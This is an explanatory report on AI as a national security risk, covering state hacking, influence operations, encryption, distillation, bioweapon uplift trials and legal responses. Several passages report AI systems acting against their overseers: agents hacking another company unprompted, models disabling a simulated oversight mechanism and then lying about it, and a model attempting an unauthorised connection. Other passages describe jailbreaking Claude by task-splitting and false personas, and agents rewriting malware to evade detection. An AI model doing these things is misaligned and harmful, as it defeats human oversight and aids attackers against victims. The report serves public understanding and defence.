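# AI as a national security risk: misuse by hostile actors, rogue systems and the legal response

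## What makes AI a national security matter?

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security matter because hostile states, terrorists and criminals can use it to do harm, and because an AI system can itself take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Security agencies have long dealt with people who misuse technology, but they have very little experience of software that takes harmful actions without instructions. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without being told to. The law on both problems is new, and much of it still consists of bills, voluntary agreements and announcements.

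### Models, weights and safeguards

Both worries centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Statutes that use the term define it by computing power, cost or revenue. Developers train such a model with software that works through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the strength of the connections inside a network until the results improve. These connection strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and its maker can no longer withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can delete their copies, but a determined user will find another. More than 100 independent experts wrote the report, and their advisers included nominees from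 over 30 countries.

A model on its own only produces output, such as text or computer code. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can take many steps towards a task with little supervision. This makes a large difference to security, because an agent may be able to carry out a break-in itself instead of just explaining the software flaw to a person.

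Developers try to prevent harmful help by training the model to refuse, filtering what goes in and comes out, and checking who holds an account. Some users still get round these safeguards, which is called jailbreaking, by rewording a request or splitting it into small, innocent-looking steps. A company that controls every point of access can combine its safeguards, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that using the full set can make a model very secure, though not perfectly so. Most of these safeguards no longer apply to an open-weight model, because the user can run it on a private machine, where no company watches the account, and retrain it until it stops refusing. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS put the cost of such retraining at a few hundred dollars in notes on an American executive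 order (CNAS, 2023). Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data, though the model may lose some useful knowledge as well.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm. Because a person chose the target, there is someone to deter, arrest or sanction under the law. The factual question is then how much "uplift" the AI provided, which is the specialist term for the ability it gave that person beyond what other available tools would have given.

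Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system cannot direct, limit or stop what it does. In such a case, no human chose the harmful act. Prosecutors in a hacking case normally have to prove that a person meant to break in, but here they may find only a company that gave its AI agent a legitimate task. The threat of prison cannot deter software, but the law can still place duties on the people who built or deployed the system.

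A system can go rogue in this way without malice or awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. In a more worrying test, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so.

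That assessment uses "loss of control" narrowly, for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and concludes from evidence up to December 2025 that AI systems could not yet cause this. Writers on the 2026 break-ins also use the term for shorter and smaller failures. The wider sense suits the law better, because a statute that applied only after an irreversible loss would come too late to be of much use.

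Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a thief breaks into a company's network and takes over the AI agent it runs for its staff. This is misuse, because the thief intends the theft. But the company has also lost control of a system it was responsible for and whose permissions it had set. Customers will ask why the agent had access to their money, even as prosecutors look for the thief. A person might also deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that such systems should be free of restrictions.

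In practice, a defender may not know which problem it faces, and whoever runs a server under attack has to respond before anyone has settled the question. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that several American banks say they cannot tell whether an AI agent that gets into a customer's account is rogue or is collecting data on the customer's behalf. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, whose letter to the White House prompted that article, gave another example. The Canadian firm Cohere had reported that Qwen, a Chinese-developed model, tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China during a test (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026). Somebody could have planted that behaviour, or the model could have malfunctioned.

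### What lifts a risk above ordinary crime

Most harm from AI comes from ordinary crime or faulty products. Police handle fraud and blackmail, while regulators and civil courts deal with chatbots that give bad advice. Officials and researchers have not agreed on a single test for when a risk becomes a national security matter, but four considerations come up often.

The scale of possible harm is one reason AI is a national security matter. Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center count an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these figures from the definitions of a "critical incident" or "critical risk" in certain laws on frontier AI. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it lets a company know when a duty begins.

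The involvement of a foreign adversary can make AI misuse a national security matter even when the damage is small. A hostile government can shelter its hackers from arrest and ignore a foreign court's judgment, so the threat of legal action deters them much less. The victim's government then turns to intelligence work, sanctions and export controls (legal requirements to get a licence before sending goods, software or technology abroad).

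The CNA article *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes critical infrastructure as the sectors on which a country's economy and security depend, such as banking, energy and emergency services. An attack on these sectors hurts people who never dealt with the attacker or the AI company. However, disruption alone does not prove that an attack took place. When a run of outages in November 2026 halted air travel in the United States and interfered with some services at the bank JPMorgan Chase, the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems and ruled out cyberattacks.

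Finally, courts could not repair some of the harm afterwards. Cantwell and Rounds argued that AI can find software weaknesses and help attackers use them faster than many organisations can respond, because testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months. With scams and petty hacking, society can build defences after the harm appears. Transformer's *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks*, a news article of March 2025, explains why this approach fails for an engineered pandemic, where waiting for the first case could itself be the disaster. No damages award could make up for such a pandemic, and the company that owed the money might well be bankrupt.

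A risk need not meet all four tests. If a lone citizen started a pandemic, it would qualify because of its scale, even with no foreign state involved. A foreign spy copying a weapon design would also qualify, though the theft may injure nobody.

### How governments came to this view

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), put both threats into one legal definition on 30 October 2023. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Its three examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks,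 or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards because, as Scharre pointed out, users can train them away.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and the orders he signed that year aimed mostly at reducing regulation. Britain, which had founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name reflected a shift in emphasis, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the same shift in Washington. "Safety" under Biden had included work on making AI systems follow human values, while "security" under Trump had more to do with outside threats such as cyberattacks. Security remained the theme of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and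 which asks developers to submit new models voluntarily for government review. Three days later he told the national security agencies, for which AI is an asset as well as a threat, to speed up their own use of frontier models and ensure that the systems they adopt are "controllable".

The break-ins of 2026 led officials to speak again about unauthorised action by AI systems. In mid-September Trump still dismissed fears of an AI takeover, saying "the whole thing is a hoax", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. On 29 September he presented an accord with six technology executives that calls on companies to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and to ensure that AI systems do not hack into other systems unintentionally. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed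 his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which explains the name of the body that followed.

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. According to press accounts cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter gives it 120 days to report and includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. By mid-November the administration had announced no such requirement.

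Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now sits in the cabinet. In a speech on 12 October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised that the government "will legislate wherever necessary", though this promise changes no law. He also said that no country can isolate itself from models that developers distribute openly, and that Britain would make AI a central focus of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

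### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Some researchers think the language of emergency misdescribes the problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They called AI "normal" because they see it as a tool with very large effects, like electricity and the internet, rather than a separate species. On a strong reading of their position, existing institutions can absorb AI's harms much as they absorbed those of earlier technologies.

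In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan classify opinions about AI on two axes. One is how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow-moving organisations. Many heads of AI companies take the first seriously but not the second, and defenders of the status quo do the reverse. The three researchers argue for taking both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They think institutions provide stability but also "need serious reforms". Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they doubt that aligning models and restricting their spread can be enough. They want policy to centre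 on resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it.

Part of their evidence is a set of trials in which AI agents attempted open-ended research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Those results bear on how fast AI might transform science, but they are much less reassuring about hacking, where success is easy to check because the intruder either gets in or does not. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026 after the break-ins in the newsletter that carries their work, concedes something close to this. It admits to too much confidence that companies would take basic precautions, and to underestimating how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. It also defends the prediction that trouble would arrive gradually. The rogue agents were discovered while they were still far from causing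 serious harm, and they were bad at hiding their traces.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. In a set of lectures (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he argues that the main 2026 attack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, and he puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That figure is a personal judgement with no experiment behind it. Someone who rejects it, or who doubts that AI systems have motives at all, can still see a security problem. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal, accepts that governments, non-state actors and criminals can use these tools to do harm, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

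The disagreement is mainly about whether small failures will continue to give warning before a large one. In 2026 they did, but AI companies often disclosed them weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the evidence. Governments can make little use of these warnings while they remain inside a company.

### The kinds of legal response

Testing and reporting duties come first because a government has to find out what a model can do and what it has done. It can then try to deny hostile users access through export controls or checks on customers. These measures do not stop a company's own agent from going rogue, and they come too late for weights that are already public. An order to shut down a system can work against both hostile use and rogue behavior, provided that the government can compel whoever is running it. Liability gives developers and operators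 a reason to take care by making them pay for harm, but a lawsuit will not deter a foreign intelligence service. Governments need international rules to deal with foreign intelligence services and with attacks launched from states that tolerate them.

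## How do hostile states use AI, and what does it add?

Intelligence services were breaking into networks, stealing money and spreading propaganda long before they had AI, so its importance depends on how much more it lets them do. The gain is clearest in hacking, where AI agents now do work that used to need a team. The gain is much harder to find in covert propaganda, even though experiments show that chatbots can be very persuasive.

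Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose models the spies used. These companies can see the requests sent to their servers, so they have details that outsiders lack, but they also decide which cases to publish. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, sees only the misuse of its own products, and that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid its monitoring. The public record therefore probably misses some of the most careful users.

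### Cyber espionage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

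The group had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person chose a target, and the software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked like routine security work. The hackers also got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. Copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to breaking in and the choice of what to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

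Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but this does not show how much the group would have achieved without AI. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

Security researchers criticised the report because Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that would have let other defenders look for the same intruders. Outsiders also could not check the 80 to 90% figure. A handful of successes from about 30 attempts looks modest for what the company called a "fundamental shift", though attacks that mostly fail can still be worthwhile if each attempt takes the operator only a few minutes.

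Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and this time the company published technical traces for several cases. One concerns a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software behind a drone's vision system. It also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. Microsoft's researchers had separately described that method in July 2026, so at least part of the account has a source other than Anthropic.

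AI helped most in this case by speeding up repairs to malicious software. Once security companies learn to recognise such software, its makers normally have to spend time rewriting it. The Russian group's AI agents watched for detections and rebuilt the software until security products stopped flagging it. If this works reliably, defenders lose one of their main ways of making espionage harder.

It can be hard to tell whether a state is behind a hacking campaign. Anthropic traced one campaign against roughly 50 organisations to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who were probably based in Changsha. Their AI agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage, and the group did collect foreign military documents. But it concentrated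 its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, and one student was interviewing for a job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic's account does not establish that the government ordered the campaign.

Anthropic found criminals and a lone activist working in much the same way, and concluded that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is. This makes it harder to blame a state, which matters for the rules on state responsibility discussed later. AI supplied cheap labour, which lets a small group attack many targets at once. None of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious ones.

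None of these hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so they may understate what a state could do with a stronger one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), headed by Richard Horne, warned in November 2026 that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency tied this forecast to old weaknesses that British organisations had failed to fix.

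### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, probably the largest theft of its kind. According to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026), two private tracing firms blamed North Korean hackers within a day, and the FBI did so on 31 October. Binance's partners froze close to $3 billion in the first 24 hours, and the company is covering its customers' losses. The theft matters for national security because North Korea probably spends such money on nuclear weapons and missiles.

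The FBI did not explain how the thieves got in, as IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) noted. President Trump doubted the FBI's conclusion, saying "We don't know if it's North Korea" (Yeni Şafak, *FBI: North Korea stole $6B in crypto from Binance*, 2026). Binance at first suspected an engineer's compromised laptop, then found other possible points of entry. It promised a fuller technical report at the end of its investigation.

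These early accounts don't establish what, if anything, AI added to the theft. The FBI had blamed the same North Korean operation for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so very large thefts of this kind were already possible. A company's own use of AI can also add to the danger, because connecting an AI tool to internal systems gives intruders something new to take over.

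### Influence operations

AI should be useful to propagandists, since it can argue fluently in any major language at almost no cost. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on its persuasiveness, with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those who talked to elite debaters moved 8.3 points towards the proposal. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours.

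In a separate experiment with real money, participants talked to an AI system or a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which would help a propagandist. But the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later.

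Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a test much closer to a covert campaign. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that works out at 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

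These results are consistent once exposure is taken into account. Hackenburg's participants had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on one political question, while most people who open a chatbot want help with something else. A covert campaign can rarely hold anyone's attention for that long, and pushing harder risks being detected. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that campaigning in general has the same problem, because getting attention is harder than persuading someone who is already listening. By an estimate it cites, AI persuasion is cheaper than traditional methods but not radically so, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter against $100, once the cost of reaching people is included.

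The influence operations that companies have caught mostly failed to attract much of an audience. Anthropic described nine in its 2026 report and rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but few real people reacted. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached category four because a radio station founded by the Wagner mercenary group broadcast its material every day, which gave it an audience that AI had not built.

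AI saved these operations a lot of work. Three Iranian propaganda bodies used Claude to write campaign plans, operating manuals and lists of targets, and to turn official bulletins into posts in several languages that seemed to come from independent voices. Staff and contractors serving Russian state media used it to edit copy. A government can run more campaigns this way, even if each one persuades hardly anybody.

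Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI persuasion has no visible effect outside experiments. He cites an American campaign in the 2026 midterm elections whose chatbots got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters they texted. He also notes that Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated advertising and still fell short of their polls, but this is weak evidence because many other things affect an election. Known cases may also be misleading, since a covert campaign that works well may be one that nobody has discovered. And if a hostile state controlled a chatbot that millions of people used every day, a shift of one percentage point could decide a close vote.

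### Encryption

A state able to break widely used encryption could read other governments' secrets, so a series of announcements in late 2026 caused alarm. The announcements concern two separate sets of discoveries, which some early coverage confused with each other.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model. One sets out a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for post-quantum cryptography. They protect messages and digital signatures against quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if built large enough. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found the attack far short of breaking either standard. At the sizes in use, it would take much more computing power than older attacks, which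 are themselves impractical. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) explains that a mathematical advance can weaken an assumption behind a system without giving anyone a usable way to break it.

On 2 December, American security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use today, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. OpenAI and Anthropic then said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They did not name the algorithms or say how much easier the flaws make an attack.

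Little changes immediately for most people. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the new discovery "valid" but said that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people need not worry about their bank accounts. Governments have more to fear, because a foreign agency can copy encrypted traffic now and store it until it can read it, and a diplomatic cable or a weapon design may still be valuable in ten years.

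The sensible response is to replace the older cryptographic methods sooner. Britain aims to move its highest-priority services by 2031 and everything else by 2035. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, promised a faster timetable for retiring vulnerable methods but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Companies are moving more quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to convert their systems by mid-2027, and Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a common older method, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026). Neither the agencies nor the companies reported that a hostile state had made the same discoveries, but such a state would have good reason to keep them secret.

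### Why states want the models themselves

A spy who rents a model from an American company leaves a record there, and the company can close the account. Having a comparable model of one's own avoids both problems. One way to get one is to steal a model's weights, which also lets the thief train away its safeguards. But the thief must break into a well-guarded company and then find enough computing power to run the model. Criminals now try to reach unreleased models too. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking gang that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to use a Claude model before its release. The gang wanted to use the model rather than steal its weights, and every attempt failed.

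Distillation lets a developer imitate a strong model without such a break-in. The developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about doing it secretly to a competitor's model, usually through fake accounts. The most valuable material is the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model trained on it can improve at many kinds of task. The imitation may be worse than the original in some areas.

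Anthropic reported distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories between February and September 2026. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba from May to July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and collected the answers for training. The forwarding exposed sensitive Chinese and Russian information. One request came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Others contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

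Outsiders cannot check these figures against Anthropic's private records, and the company competes with the laboratories it accuses. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to companies, not to the Chinese government. In its own research, it found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, while the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Several of these laboratories also publish their models' weights, so any such skills could spread well beyond China. It is unclear how much of the laboratories' progress came from distillation and how much from their own research, which also matters for export controls on chips and models.

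Safeguards can work, at least for the model that has them. When the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, the safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

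## How far does AI help terrorists and criminals?

AI already lets criminals break into networks and run frauds with far fewer people. Whether it could help a terrorist make a biological or chemical weapon is much less certain. The largest laboratory trial found little benefit for beginners, but it tested models from mid-2025. Newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that hindered its participants.

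The worry is that AI widens the set of people who could cause mass harm. The argument has four premises: some people want to kill on a large scale, a lack of skill has held them back, AI can supply the skill, and no other barrier would stop them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a formula that helps to show how these fit together:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

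Because the terms multiply, AI that doubled both the number of attempts and the share that succeed would quadruple the expected harm. But a better plan adds no harm if nobody acts on it. Kempkey and her co-authors think AI will probably increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure about severity, because the physical obstacles to an attack remain. They do not estimate the size of any of these changes.

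### Motive and skill

A few groups have wanted to kill on this scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, had earlier tried to spread anthrax and failed. It had money and trained scientists, so its failure suggests that biological weapons are hard to make. Such groups are rare, but a single one could kill on this scale with a weapon that spreads from person to person.

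Biologists often describe the skill barrier as "tacit knowledge", know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity group SecureBio, that this term lumps together very different skills. A beginner can learn to handle samples cleanly in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose experimental failures that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

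They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. This supports their claim that basic skills are common, but it also weakens the second premise. If so many people can already do the basic work and almost none of them attack anyone, motive must limit attacks at least as much as skill does. AI would then matter mainly for the rare person who has the motive but lacks the training.

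### Tests of knowledge and planning

AI models do very well in biology exams. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The leading AI agents also match or exceed human experts on the tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which need both biology and software. In one demonstration, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. These results show that the models have the knowledge, but not that a beginner can get it out of them and use it.

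Researchers measure uplift, the help AI gives, by comparing people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet. Trials from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage, and an exercise by the think tank RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

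Later planning trials produced different results. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, gives an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4.

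The gain was larger still in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 57 participants worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Ten had no science background and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 knew some science and programming and did longer coding tasks.

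Recent models do not always produce good plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI developer Reflection, in which 20 beginners had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's Beam model and ten used the Chinese model Kimi K3, with no other help. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot measure how much the models help compared with the internet alone, and it was too small to rank the two models. It does suggest that an untrained person with a current model may still make no progress in five hours.

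### The trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

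Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

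Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes values below 1, which would mean AI made success less likely, so the trial cannot establish that AI helped. The upper limit makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models had a very large effect.

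Models that outscore virologists did little to help beginners in the lab, partly because the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans from November 2026, shows that this contributed to the result, which many people had taken as proof that laboratory work depends on manual skill. The analysis looked at a step that required no such skill: choosing the right pieces of DNA from a collection and the right way to join them.

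The original analysis credited 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step with a correct choice because the materials they had requested included the right pieces. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, or 21%, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues then read the participants' notebooks to see which pieces they had used. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, or 41%.

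The hands-on work still mattered, since 17 people who had chosen correctly failed anyway. Both groups also named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a movement looks like. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models. Until such trials produce results, the evidence from real laboratories comes from models more than a year old.

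The evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* comparison reports that a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift, but the trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions together. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that two later Claude models, when operating a computer in tests, sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. This is evidence that the safeguards failed in those tests, but it doesn't show how much closer the help would have brought anyone to a chemical weapon.

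### Barriers other than knowledge

An attacker who knows what to do must still get materials and equipment, and work unnoticed for weeks or months. Anthropic argued in 2025 that some of these barriers are falling, because made-to-order DNA is getting cheaper and suppliers sell standard kits for many procedures. Governments can raise the barriers. In November 2026 Homeland Security Newswire noted that new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA aim to deter bioterrorism. States must also outlaw biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540, which a later section explains.

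The claim that nothing else would stop an attacker is therefore too strong. Forecasters seem to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a doubled risk of a pandemic would still be serious.

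Trained scientists face fewer of these barriers than beginners, and some already get around access restrictions to use AI. Anthropic described five cases from 2026 in which researchers in countries it does not serve used Claude for work that could support either medicine or weapons. In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help writing a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily. The request came through a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic closed the accounts, the operator returned within days, and the platform began sending sensitive questions to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse.

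In another case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how certain viruses evade the immune system, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

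Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a "relatively limited" effect on biological risk, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's summary of a September 2026 New York Times analysis. He thinks this could change as developers improve models built for biology. Some of these models can already design working viruses that do not exist in nature. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes 16 such viruses from Stanford and the Arc Institute, all of which infect bacteria, not people.

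### Hacking, extortion and fraud

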